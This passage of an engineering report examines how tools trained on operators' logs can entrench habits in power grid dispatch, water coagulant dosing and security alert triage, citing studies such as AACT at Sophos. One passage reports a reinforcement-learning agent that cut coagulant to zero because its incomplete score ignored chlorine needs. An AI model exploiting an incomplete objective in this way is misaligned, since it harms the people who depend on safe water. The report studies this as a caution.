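Two patterns account for many of the disagreements. The network chose rare actions even less often than the experts did, and it confused actions that the experts had taken in nearly identical situations. It was right 93% of the time when the most similar recorded situation had the same correct action, but only 44% of the time when that situation had a different one. De Jong and colleagues suspect the cause is that the experts' simulations used forecasts of production and consumption, which the network never received. Dispatchers' logs can also omit information that influenced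 a decision, such as a weather report or a phone call.

The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that during unplanned outages the combined system did better than the expert it had learned from. De Jong and colleagues hypothesize that the network's bias towards common actions helped, because an action that works in many situations is more robust than one that is ideal in only a few. If so, a narrower range of actions can be an improvement. But the simulated grid always had the same design, and real grids change often. After a new line or a large solar park comes into service, a remedy that used to be rare may become the one dispatchers need.

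Copying errors can lead the grid into unfamiliar situations. De Jong and colleagues suggest a known remedy called DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. A simulated expert can do this any number of times, but dispatchers have less time, and their labels would help against entrenchment only if they labeled each situation before seeing the tool's advice.

### Training labels from simulated results

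A simulator can also supply the training labels. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, argue that ordinary imitation passes on the expert's biases, because it records one action as right and treats all the others as equally wrong. They ran a greedy expert on a simulated grid with 118 substations and kept the simulated result of every action it considered. If ρₐ is the highest line loading after action *a*, as a fraction of the limit, the label for that action is

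label(a) = exp((1 − ρₐ)/0.01) / Σ_b exp((1 − ρ_b)/0.01)

where the sum covers all the possible actions *b*. Suppose that three actions would leave the worst line at 85%, 86% and 95% of its limit. Ordinary imitation labels them 100%, 0% and 0%. This formula gives about 73%, 27% and almost nothing, so the model learns that the second action is nearly as good as the first.

The resulting agent performed 17% better than the greedy expert and also beat agents trained on ordinary labels. Its outcome labels come from physics and give every action a score, whether or not the expert would have chosen it. This solves much of the action coverage problem.

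The greedy expert's choices determined which situations the simulation reached, and Hassouna and colleagues stored no labels when no action could clear the congestion, so the worst situations are missing from the training data. The score also measures only the load on the most heavily loaded line, one step ahead.

A grid company could apply the same idea to its dispatchers' log by replaying each recorded situation and simulating the alternatives. This would expose an accepted error whenever a much better action had been available. It could also mark a good decision as bad, for example when a dispatcher avoided a breaker that only the dispatchers know is worn. When the best simulated action is much better than the chosen one, engineers should therefore ask the dispatcher about it before deciding whether to correct the label.

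### GridOptions: several plans and a human choice

TenneT's GridOptions tool offers dispatchers plans for where and when to switch, without imitating dispatchers or simulated experts. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid that has nine controllable substations. The tool offers its plans in the evening, when dispatchers check whether the next day's forecast flows are safe.

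The tool first calculates the flows for every permitted topology at each time step of the day, with and without the loss of an element. It keeps the topologies whose flows stay within limits, preferring those that remain safe for many hours. A plan is a sequence of topologies through the day, and each step has a penalty that combines line loading with the amount of switching. The tool varies the weights in that penalty many times to find plans that suit different priorities. It then groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30. A more accurate simulator checks these before the dispatcher sees them.

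Grouping plans by substation keeps them varied, because a plan that uses an unpopular substation still gets a place. Dispatchers' usual plans are the benchmark to beat, whereas imitation learning would try to reproduce them. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20% compared with no switching. They also report a significant improvement over plans that operators often consider, but give no figures for it.

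The first version that TenneT put into service is more limited and gives dispatchers a fixed shortlist of plans. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and dispatchers would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before using it. The team updates the shortlist less often, for example once a month, after analysing many past days and discussing new plans with the operators.

A shortlist can entrench operators' habits even though no model learns from the log. If operators favour familiar plans in these discussions, the list will come to reflect that preference, and dispatchers will then practise only what is on it. The full search still runs offline, so engineers can check for this by recording which plans the group rejected and calculating how those plans would have performed since. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest two additions to the tool that would also help: letting dispatchers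 enter their own plans for comparison, and alerting them when the tool recommends an action for the first time.

### What a simulator check catches and what it misses

A simulator check catches violations in the scenario it models. In de Jong and colleagues' experiment, the check replaced a harmful action with no action. This prevented about 72% of the neural network's failed days when there were no outages, but only about 24% when there were unplanned outages. One likely reason for the drop is that the check simulated only one step ahead and did not include the next outage. Another is that doing nothing is a weaker response when a line has just failed.

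The model of the grid can also be wrong. Viebahn and colleagues note that day-ahead data usually contains errors, for example in the forecasts, and list a later comparison with real-time data as a possible extension. Simplified physics is another source of error. GridOptions searches with a method called DC load flow, which is fast because it ignores voltage differences, and uses the slower AC method only for its final plans. Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, studied tools of this kind in its *Network Topology Optimisation* project and concluded that the DC method is good enough for optimising thermal congestion and that AC calculations are still too slow for use within the day.

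Checking the final plans with the AC method catches plans that the DC method wrongly accepted, but not plans that it wrongly rejected, because those never reach the final check.

The calculation leaves out other dangers. An N-1 check does not cover two lines failing in the same storm. Viebahn and colleagues list voltage limits and the grid's stability in the seconds after a fault among possible extensions to GridOptions, so a plan that passes the tool's line-loading tests could still fail on either.

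The simulator also cannot detect when a series of safe decisions leaves dispatchers less prepared, because it checks each decision separately. Suppose actions A and B both relieve a line, and A's share of the log rises from 60% to 95%, as in the worked example. A passes the simulator's check every time, and each of those decisions is safe. But when the substation that A depends on closes for maintenance, the dispatchers on duty have hardly ever used B.

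Hassouna and colleagues' agent goes down the model's ranked list of actions and takes the first one that passes a check in the simulator. If several actions would pass, it takes the highest-ranked one. In a model trained on dispatchers' choices, the ranking would reflect what they usually do, so their habits would determine which of the acceptable actions the agent takes.

### What AI4REALNET has built and measured

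AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. One of its aims is co-learning, in which operators and AI learn from each other. Mussi and colleagues describe a grid assistant that would learn continuously from operators' feedback, and an air traffic tool that would learn from logged interactions with supervisors.

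CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists several methods for this. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their choices. If dispatchers avoid an action out of habit, however, this method may wrongly treat avoiding it as one of their goals. Another method lets people guide a computer search for better ways to divide airspace. The project also built an agent that learns from soft labels, the kind Hassouna and colleagues use. This agent outperformed agents that learned by trial and error.

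Most of the numerical results concern the software. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time Congestion Management* (2025) tested an agent on a simulated grid of 14 substations while other programs disturbed its input data. One of these programs reduced the agent's performance to below 30% of normal on all three measures. The test provides useful evidence about the effects of faulty or manipulated data, but it cannot show how operators' habits change because no operators took part.

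The project's evaluation plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. The human factors CORDIS lists are workload, trust, usability, co-learning, autonomy and long-term impacts. The last three could include entrenchment, but CORDIS describes no indicator for the variety of operators' choices or for what they would choose without advice. A separate AI4REALNET module estimates an operator's stress and mental performance from heart signals, but this would not reveal entrenchment either, because a dispatcher can be calm, alert and satisfied with the tool while using fewer and fewer remedies.

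The missing indicator would be simple to calculate. If *p*ᵢ is the share of unaided choices that went to action *i* in similar situations, the effective number of actions in use is

1 / Σ pᵢ²

In the worked example, where habits adapt to the log, the unaided share of action A rises from 60% to 80% and then 90%, while the effective number of actions falls from 1.92 to 1.47 and then 1.22. Engineers would have to calculate this number for each dispatcher and for the whole team, and compare results under similar grid conditions, because a change in the grid can also reduce the number of useful actions.

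A mirroring function could show this number to the operators it describes, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues list mirroring among the functions GridOptions does not yet have.

### Which tools are in use

GridOptions is one of two TenneT tools in service. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that TenneT has also deployed ReFlow, an analysis platform that runs standard security calculations at least ten times faster than before. Faster calculation also matters for imitation, because slow simulation was one of the main reasons for copying experts.

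Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, uses a more autonomous tool that buys control energy (the short-notice power that keeps supply and demand in balance) and activates it automatically. Operators regularly check and categorise the results, and those categories could later serve as training labels.

| Tool | Source of its advice or actions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Calculated plans and a shortlist reviewed with operators | In use at TenneT |
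| ReFlow | Physical simulation | In use at TenneT |
| Swissgrid's tool | Predicted need and the cheapest offers | In use |
| RTE's 2017 proposal | Dispatchers' past actions, with a simulator check | Research |
| De Jong and colleagues' network | Choices of two simulated experts | Research |
| Hassouna and colleagues' agent | Simulated results of every action | Research |
| AI4REALNET's assistant | Several learning methods | Research, tested within the project |

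*AINETUS*, Bessa's early 2026 presentation of AI4REALNET's software, gave April 2026 as the planned date for combining the components on a computer at RTE. That is a step towards a trial, not use by dispatchers on shift. The idea that a learning tool would entrench dispatchers' habits is therefore still an inference from how such tools would work, and no one has observed it in a working grid control room.

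### Why RAND's simulated grid got worse

A simulation by the American research organisation RAND found a different way for AI to harm a grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) modelled a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for consumers in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff, and everyone loses when supply and demand don't match. The players take turns at random, usually choosing a good option but occasionally a bad one.

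In the main experiment, players with AI could choose any possible level of production or consumption, while the others could only move a little from their current level. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times, for 1,000 turns. With few AI users, the total payoff rose slowly towards its best value, near zero. With more AI users, it rose faster, but more runs later collapsed towards a much worse state, at about −4.5 million. The paper is inconsistent about whether the grid was still stable with six AI users of each type.

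The collapse happened because players with every option available sometimes made very large mistakes, which the next players often could not compensate for. Players without AI made only small mistakes, which others could correct. When the researchers gave AI users the same narrow range of options as players without AI, the runs settled at about −970,000, much better than the collapsed state but worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with few AI users. Giving AI users other advantages, such as faster decisions or more reliable communications, did not cause a similar decline.

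RAND's article for general readers describes these as simulations of "a working power grid", which overstates their realism. The players are not dispatchers, and "AI" in the main experiment means only a longer list of options. Tapia and colleagues call the work exploratory and limit their findings to one algorithm.

No player in this game learns from a log, and no model retrains on anyone's choices. Performance fell because some players had too many options and used them badly, whereas entrenchment leaves operators with too few, so the fixes for these problems can conflict. Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the actions open to AI, which would prevent large, erratic moves. But if a grid company limited the tool to actions dispatchers have usually taken, it could never suggest the remedies they have neglected.

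## Water treatment doses learned from plant records

Grid engineers can simulate a remedy that no dispatcher has tried, but water engineers usually can't simulate an untried chemical dose. In *Machine Learning in Water Coagulation Optimization*, a presentation for the engineering company Jacobs, Diakubama notes that coagulation has no simple equation, so operators choose doses from experience, intuition and trial and error. A model that learns from a plant's records therefore depends heavily on the doses its operators have tried.

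### How operators choose a dose

River water carries particles too small to settle on their own. In coagulation, operators add a metal salt such as alum or ferric chloride, which makes the particles clump together so that they sink or a filter catches them. Operators judge the result mainly by turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Settled turbidity is the turbidity after the clumps have sunk.

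Operators usually find a dose with a jar test, which Liu (2022) describes in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*. They take samples of the incoming water, add a different dose to each and pick the dose that leaves the water clearest. They then tend to add more than that dose, so that the treated water will still meet the standards if the river changes.

Operators run jar tests infrequently, and the effects of a wrong dose take time to appear. When Liu changed the dose at a small test plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, the organic matter in the filtered water began to respond after about 30 minutes and took about three hours to respond fully. According to the summary of a talk at the water conference WCW (2026), the full delay is hours and sometimes days.

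### Predicting the dose or predicting the water

Some models predict the dose that operators would set for a given raw water. Tochio, do Nascimento and Lautenschlager (2023), in *Coagulant dosage prediction in the water treatment process*, trained neural networks to do this on records from a full-scale plant. Other models predict the quality of the treated water from the raw water and a dose. *Comparing artificial and deep neural network models for prediction of coagulant amount* covers both tasks with six years of operating data, and reports that models that process sequences of readings were more accurate when conditions changed.

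A dose-prediction model's error is the difference between the dose it predicts and the dose operators recorded. Suppose that jar tests indicate a dose of 20 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and operators dose 15% above that, so they record 23 mg/L. A model that predicts 23.3 mg/L has an error of 0.3 mg/L, while one that predicts 20.5 mg/L has an error of 2.5 mg/L. An engineer who picks the model with the lower error will pick the one that reproduces the overdose.

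Retraining could even raise the dose. If operators treat the model's 23 like a jar test result and add their usual 15%, they will log 26.5, and after the model is retrained on that, 30.4. No study here reports such a spiral, and operators would probably notice the chemical bill, but the error figure would not prevent it.

In *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that most machine-learning tools for dosing learn from human judgments, and that operators often overestimate doses. They trained a water-quality model on jar tests instead. Their system, which also optimised the mixing speed, used 33.7% less coagulant in on-site evaluations.

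Water-quality models can learn from ordinary plant records too. *Data-driven modeling techniques for prediction of settled water turbidity* (2024) uses 2,527 records from eight years at one full-scale plant. Its best neural network had a typical error of about 0.06 NTU on test records, where settled turbidity ranged from 0.16 to 0.65 NTU. The researchers chose the test records at random, so many were close in time to training records. The error in a new year would probably be higher.

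That accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned how a dose affects the water. In the same study, the best simple linear model didn't use the coagulant dose as an input and still tracked turbidity moderately well, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers also removed readings more than two standard deviations from the mean, which removes faulty data but can also discard real spikes, when a wrong dose matters most.

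For the Woodland Davis plant in California, Diakubama reports that a model trained on data from 2017 to 2019 had an average error of 0.18 NTU and caught 80% of turbidity spikes. An optimiser then compared the predicted turbidity and the cost of different doses. Over five months it recommended monthly average doses of 18.6 to 26.2 mg/L where the plant had used 20.8 to 28.5, for a projected saving of 9%. The accuracy of that projection depends on how well the model predicts turbidity at doses the operators did not use.

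### What the log cannot show about a lower dose

Here is an invented log from a plant that always raises its dose after storms. Each cell gives the number of records and the average settled turbidity.

| Raw water | 18 mg/L | 23 mg/L | 30 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 records, 0.40 NTU | 900 records, 0.30 NTU | None |
| After a storm | None | None | 200 records, 0.50 NTU |

An engineer can use the log to compare two doses in calm water. After storms, the log contains only doses of 30 mg/L, so it can't show whether 23 mg/L would have been enough. Ten more years of the same practice would add more records at 30 mg/L but none at other doses.

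A model trained on this log can also misjudge the effect of coagulant. The highest dose coincides with the cloudiest water, so a model with no information about storms would learn that coagulant makes water cloudier. Even with that information, a model can't separate the storm's effect from the dose's, because storms and high doses always occur together in this log.

*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) states that a program can join fragments of recorded operations into a better sequence but can't learn operations missing from the data.

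In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe meeting this problem when they tried to cut the energy use of working cooling plants in two large facilities. Their historical data came from a fixed rule-based controller that had kept many settings constant. The model they trained on it often predicted from weather and demand alone, without using the settings, yet its prediction error was low.

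They found the fault with a test like the one on the drone controller, changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what cooling engineers expected. For example, running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. A water team could test a model the same way, by raising the dose and checking the predicted turbidity against jar tests.

Choosing the inputs more carefully fixed part of the problem. To address the rest, Luo and colleagues trained only on data from their own agent, which had deliberately tried varied settings. They dropped the old controller's records, although there were about ten times as many. The system cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other, but the trials were too short to show how much each fix contributed.

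### Testing a new policy on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that an old policy produced. (A policy here is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing an action in each state.) *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends it to the process industries as a way to assess a controller before anyone installs it. The basic method, importance weighting, counts each record more heavily if the new policy would choose that action more often than the old one did:

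V = (1/n) Σ [π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)] · rᵢ

Here *n* is the number of records, and *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the state, action and result in record *i*. The two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old policies choose that action in that state.

For each of the 1,000 calm records above, *r* is 1 if the water missed its turbidity target and 0 if it met it. The new policy always uses 18 mg/L. Operators chose that dose in 100 of the records, or 10% of the time, so each of those records has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the other 900 have a weight of zero. If 4 of the 100 missed the target, the new policy's estimated failure rate is 4 × 10/1,000, or 4%.

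Now suppose the new policy uses 23 mg/L after storms. The dose was 30 mg/L in all 200 storm records, and the new policy never chooses that dose, so every weight is zero. The formula then returns a failure rate of 0%, even though the records contain no evidence of how the new policy would perform after storms.

The weights should average about 1, which provides a simple check. They do in the calm example but average zero in the storm example. A few relevant records are not much better than none, though. If operators had used 23 mg/L in 2 of the 200 storms, each of those records would have a weight of 100, and one missed target would put the estimated failure rate at 50%.

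For human operators, π_old (the probability of choosing each dose in given conditions) is also unknown, so engineers have to estimate it from the log. If operators used 18 mg/L only on days when they had an unrecorded reason to expect the water to be easy to treat, engineers will wrongly attribute the good results to the low dose.

Delayed effects reduce the usable data further. To judge three low doses in a row, the method needs records of three low doses in a row. If operators chose each low dose independently 10% of the time, only one three-dose sequence in 1,000 qualifies.

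### What researchers did with operators' records at Drayton Valley

Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), who worked with records from a real drinking-water plant, report that earlier researchers explicitly avoided offline training on operator data because it covered too few of the possible actions. They cite the cooling project, where the old data came from a programmed controller rather than from people. The objection also applies to human operators' records, to the extent that operators repeat the same actions.

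Janjua and colleagues trained a model on operators' records to predict sensor readings, not to choose doses. The plant has 480 sensors that report every second. The model predicted, for example, the pressure on a filter over roughly the next 100 seconds, and it kept learning as new readings arrived. They tested it by replaying recorded data in order. In a replay of the first week of December, a version that stopped learning after training on November data kept making inaccurate predictions, while the version that kept learning corrected its errors.

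Prediction avoids most of the coverage problem because it estimates what will happen if operators carry on as usual, and the log contains many examples of that. The estimate becomes less reliable once operators change their doses in response to the predictions.

Three years later, the Alberta group was still studying prediction at the plant. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* that the plant has no simulator and that safety concerns limit direct experiments. They built a model of the plant that finds the moments in the log most similar to the current one and replays what came next, so it never produces behaviour outside the records. Neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps, while the replay method's predictions of filter pressure stayed fairly realistic over 30,000 steps.

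### Is the extra dose waste or a safety margin?

Liu argues that the extra coagulant operators add is wasteful. Coagulant costs money, and too much of it can clog filter membranes. Operators add extra because they can't react quickly, so a controller that adjusts the dose every few minutes should not need to.

But Liu (2016), a different author with the same surname, found that real-time dosing depends heavily on accurate online measurements and needs good error detection. If a raw-water sensor gets dirty and reads too low, an automatic system may cut the dose when it should raise it. An operator who always adds 15% to the dose has some protection against unnoticed faults.

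An experiment at Drayton Valley shows that a habit can serve a purpose engineers have missed. In the winter of 2021, Liu let an agent control the coagulant dose at the test plant. The agent lost points for using chemicals and for filtered turbidity above 0.3 NTU. The river was under ice and very clean, so in all five runs the agent learned to cut the dose to zero.

That was the best policy under the scoring rule, but the rule was incomplete. Coagulant also removes organic matter, which would otherwise use up the chlorine that disinfects the water, and regulators set strict requirements for free chlorine. The researchers learned from operators and engineers how important this was, then added a stand-in for chlorine to the score. On the harder task, with a decision every three seconds, the agent showed no improvement in ten hours. A run with a decision every three minutes looked better, but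 Liu cautions that this could have been luck or cleaner water.

Whether a dose is excessive also depends on the goal. At Melbourne's Winneke plant, Diakubama's model recommended about 8% less alum when the aim was to use as little as possible, and 10% to 20% more when the aim was to remove as much organic matter as possible.

If the log stores the jar-test result beside the final dose, engineers can see how much extra operators added and when. An extra amount that grows before forecast storms, or while a sensor is unreliable, is a response to risk. A constant extra 15% could be an unexamined habit or a deliberate margin, and only the operators can say which. It is safer to have the model estimate the minimum dose and let engineers set the margin as a written rule, because a model trained on the total dose can't separate the minimum from the margin.

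Repeated retraining can eliminate the margin between the usual dose and the jar-test dose. Suppose the usual dose is 23 mg/L and the jar-test dose is 20. If a tool trims 5% from the usual dose and each retraining treats the trimmed dose as the usual one, the dose falls to 21.9 mg/L, then 20.8, then 19.7, which is below the jar-test dose. The water may still meet its targets throughout while the river stays calm.

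### Trials, jar tests and withheld advice

The most direct way to fill a gap in the log is to try the missing dose within limits. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020) describes the Drayton Valley test plant as a small plant inside the larger one. Limits help only if they are well chosen. Liu's agent could reach zero because its permitted range included it. A winter trial also provides little information about the spring melt, when the river is cloudiest.

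Jar tests provide labels that don't depend on what operators usually do, and they can cover low doses without supplying the water to customers. But *Data-driven modeling techniques* points out that mixing power and the ratio of surface area to volume don't scale neatly from a jar to a full-size tank, so engineers need to check the results against the plant. The tester should also fix the range of doses beforehand, because if they test only doses close to the tool's recommendation, the tool will already have narrowed the choice.

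A tool can also withhold advice where it has little data. Luo and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Their system kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for a quantity that must stay below the limit *u*, σ is the spread between the networks, and α sets how cautious the system is. In a water version with a limit of 0.6 NTU and α = 2, a predicted turbidity of 0.4 passes if the spread is 0.05, since the total is 0.5. It fails if the spread is 0.15, since the total is 0.7. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the cooling system hands control back to the existing controller when no action is safe.

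Networks that learned from the same one-sided log can agree and all be wrong in the same way, so a count of similar records that used a similar dose is a useful second check. Withholding advice leaves operators without help after storms, when they may want it most, and gives the tool no new data. Running jar tests at several doses after each storm would gradually provide that data.

### Tools in use and what operators do with them

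The Alberta researchers' company, RL Core, now has a dosing agent at the Drayton Valley plant. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that chemical costs fell 13% and response time fell from 12 hours to 1, compared with operator dosing in 2025. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports that chemical use also fell 13% and that water wasted during filter cleaning fell 15%. Amii's *From Research to Reality* lists three plants in Alberta and British Columbia that use the company's technology.

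Raw water varies so much that comparisons of this kind need care. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their agent and the old controller, compared only hours with similar weather and demand, and discarded the first two hours after each switch. A water plant could do the same, but it would have to discard more than two hours, since a dose can take three hours or longer to have its full effect.

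The Drayton Valley agent sets doses itself within bounds that operators manage, so the operators' main choices are where to set the bounds and when to take over. RL Core launched a general version, RLTune, in 2026. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, co-founder Martha White says that it does not learn directly from what operators do when they take over. It learns from their earlier choices, because it starts from a year or two of plant history. Takeovers therefore don't become training examples, whether they are mistaken or good. An operator might, for instance, raise output before a big football match, which the company gives as an example of something the agent wouldn't know about.

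Two Jacobs engineers describe the company's tools in Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. The models recommend settings that have worked in similar past conditions, and operators accept or decline each one on a phone or tablet.

| Plant | What the tool advises on | Share of advice followed | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
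| Pima County, Arizona | Disinfectant | Nearly 100% | 49% |
| Vancouver, Washington | Polymer for drying sludge | Above 70% | 10% |
| Woonsocket, Rhode Island | Ferric chloride for phosphorus | About 40% at first | 15% |

The plants treat wastewater, and the figures come from a company with an interest in the results. The engineers interpret rising acceptance as growing trust, but Pima County's compliance with its permit throughout is better evidence. The 49% cut there also suggests that much of the old dose was unnecessary, at least in the conditions the plant has operated in so far.

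When operators accept nearly every recommendation, the Jacobs team also has a narrower range of doses to learn from in its periodic model updates. Woonsocket's operators at first declined more than half of the recommendations, so their data still varied. The engineers also value the models because they preserve retiring operators' experience, which new staff can use from their first day. But those new staff may never set a dose unaided unless the plant has them choose one from a jar test before they see the recommendation.

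## Security alerts closed as analysts closed them before

Some computer security tools use analysts' past choices to remove alerts before anyone sees them, whereas a water operator at least sees a recommendation before declining it. If the analysts had a bad habit, the tool can keep repeating it without a further human decision.

### What a security operations centre does

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, usually around the clock. Detection software raises alerts, for example about an unfamiliar sign-in or a program that reads stored passwords. A junior analyst closes each alert as harmless or escalates it for investigation. A closed alert may get no further review (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026), so an attack that an analyst dismisses can continue undetected.

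The work resembles alarm handling in a plant, where operators also face more alarms than they can examine closely and most need no action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) note in *99% False Positives* that too many alarms make people less responsive in any system. In 2013, staff at the American retailer Target ignored an escalated alarm about malware designed to steal customers' card data. Unlike a fault in a plant, an attacker tries to hide, so outcome labels in security may arrive months late or never.

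Analysts sometimes close alarms for reasons other than thinking them false. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who said most "false positives" were correct alarms with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation has chosen to keep on an old system. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close. A model that learns from closures therefore learns which risks the organisation tolerates along with facts about attacks, and the closures may also reflect pressure to clear the queue.

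*Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage* (Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma, Sandia National Laboratories, 2016) reports a test of a very simple way to reuse analysts' decisions. An analyst labels every other alert on a subject, and software copies each label to the next alert. On past data, this halved the manual work and caught 97.18% of the alerts that analysts had escalated. The researchers state that they assume all analysts label correctly. Their software copies a wrong label to just one other alert, but in newer systems a wrong label can affect many.

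### How AACT decides what to close

Analysts at Sophos, a security company, handle alerts for many client organisations. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the system that selects the alerts those analysts see. The system predicts whether an analyst would put an alert into an investigation, which Sophos then sends to the client.

1. Software assigns the alert to a category, based on the detector and rule that raised it or on its title. Six months of alerts produced 4,002 categories.
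2. AACT calculates how often analysts investigated alerts in that category over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for this client and across all clients. It does the same for the user accounts, machines and other entities named in the alert, and adds a few other features, such as the time since the category last appeared.
3. A classifier built from many small decision trees turns these features into a probability that an analyst would investigate.
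4. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise an analyst sees it, with a threat score from 0 to 10 and the main reasons for the score.
5. The analyst's decision updates the counts within five minutes.

The feature with the most influence is the client's own investigation rate for the category:

rate = alerts investigated / alerts decided, within the time window

The short windows let AACT react within minutes, without retraining the classifier. When analysts start investigating alerts about a compromised account, the next alert about that account gets a higher score.

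### A loop without retraining

The same mechanism can repeat analysts' mistakes. Suppose analysts handle 20 alerts of one type for a client each month and investigate 4 of them, a rate of 20%. A new team then closes the next month's 20 without investigating any. The 30-day rate falls to zero, which may lower the score below the threshold even though the classifier has not changed. If it does, AACT closes later alerts of that type without an analyst seeing them.

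The formula can also make recovery harder. Once AACT closes most alerts in a category, analysts make few decisions about that category, and in some windows they make none. The rate is then zero divided by zero, which Turcotte and colleagues set to zero. A category that nobody has examined recently therefore gets the same rate as one that analysts always close. Other features, such as the number of recent alerts, may help the classifier distinguish the two.

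Turcotte and colleagues mention a more principled alternative, which is to start from an assumed rate and update it with the data. For example, engineers could add one imaginary investigation and four imaginary closures to every count. An empty window would then have a rate of 20%, and a window with 20 real closures and no real investigations would have a rate of 4%.

### What the 1.36% error rate means

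In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, or about 1.9 million. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%, where a false negative is an alert that AACT closed but an analyst should have investigated. They do not state the denominator of the live figure, and the number of wrongly closed alerts depends heavily on it:

| Possible denominator | Approximate size | Wrongly closed alerts at 1.36% |
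|---|---|---|
| Alerts that deserved investigation | 420,000 | 5,700 |
| Alerts that AACT closed | 1.9 million | 26,000 |
| All alerts | 3.1 million | 42,000 |

The 420,000 is an estimate that assumes about 13.5% of alerts deserved investigation, the same share that analysts investigated in the paper's six-month data set.

The smallest figure is the most likely. In the paper's test on a public data set, the false negative rate and the share of attacks caught add up to 100%, so the rate there is a percentage of the alerts that deserved attention. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate the same way and gives 2% as a typical upper limit for systems in use.

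In the public test, AACT missed 9% of the alerts that belonged to attacks. That figure isn't directly comparable with 1.36%, because the alerts were different and the threshold may have been too. The labels came from simulated attacks whose timing the researchers knew, so they are outcome labels. The researchers also gave AACT those correct labels as if analysts had supplied them, so the test shows how AACT performs when analysts never make mistakes.

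At Sophos, AACT wrongly closed some alerts, but most came from events that also raised other alerts, which it handled correctly. It is known to have missed two security events completely, though others may not have been discovered. Turcotte and colleagues trace the two known misses to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. Errors accepted in the log therefore affected the decisions of a running system, an effect that has only been inferred for power grids and air traffic control.

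### Keeping the machine's closures out of training

When Sophos retrains AACT, it leaves out every alert that AACT closed. This removed 728,834 of the 1,202,868 alerts in the paper's data set. Otherwise, the next model would have learned from its predecessor's closures as though analysts had made them. Adam and colleagues also found, in hospital simulations, that dropping records affected by the model's own predictions slowed its decline.

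Analysts investigated 13% of the original alerts but 34% of those left after filtering. The model therefore trains on alerts that are, on average, more suspicious than those it will process in use, and it may overestimate the probability that an alert from the full stream needs investigation. Engineers should choose the closing threshold by checking real closures instead of assuming the probabilities are accurate.

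An indirect feedback loop also remains, because analysts see the threat score and the reasons for it, which can include how often their colleagues investigated similar alerts. If a low score persuades an analyst to close an alert, the closure is recorded as the analyst's decision and stays in the training data. Turcotte and colleagues accurately claim to prevent only a "direct feedback loop". To measure the indirect loop, Sophos would need to record some analysts' decisions before showing them the score.

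### The arithmetic of an audit sample

The other safeguard is an audit sample. AACT sends analysts some of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, which tests its decisions and keeps such alerts in the training data. Each category makes up an equal part of the sample so that rare categories don't disappear, but anyone calculating an overall error rate has to weight the results by how common each category is.

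Suppose a tool closes 100,000 alerts, of which 90,000 are type A and 10,000 are type B. Auditors check 500 of each:

| Type | Closed | Audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors among all closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 360 |
| B | 10,000 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 500 |

The raw rate is 27 errors in 1,000 checks, or 2.7%. That is about three times too high, because type B supplied half of the sample but only a tenth of the closed alerts. The correct calculation weights each type by its share of the closures:

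0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.86%

If the auditors had found 25 errors in type A and 2 in type B, the raw rate would still be 2.7%, but the weighted rate would be 4.54%. A dashboard that shows only the raw rate could therefore hide a serious problem or exaggerate a small one. Turcotte and colleagues say their 1.36% comes from the audit sample but do not describe any weighting.

The 0.86% is also less certain than it looks. Each error found in type A stands for 180 closed alerts, while each one in type B stands for 20. The two errors in 500 type A checks are consistent with a true error rate from 0.05% to 1.4%, or about 45 to 1,300 errors. To estimate the total more precisely, the team should check more type A alerts, even though type B has the higher error rate.

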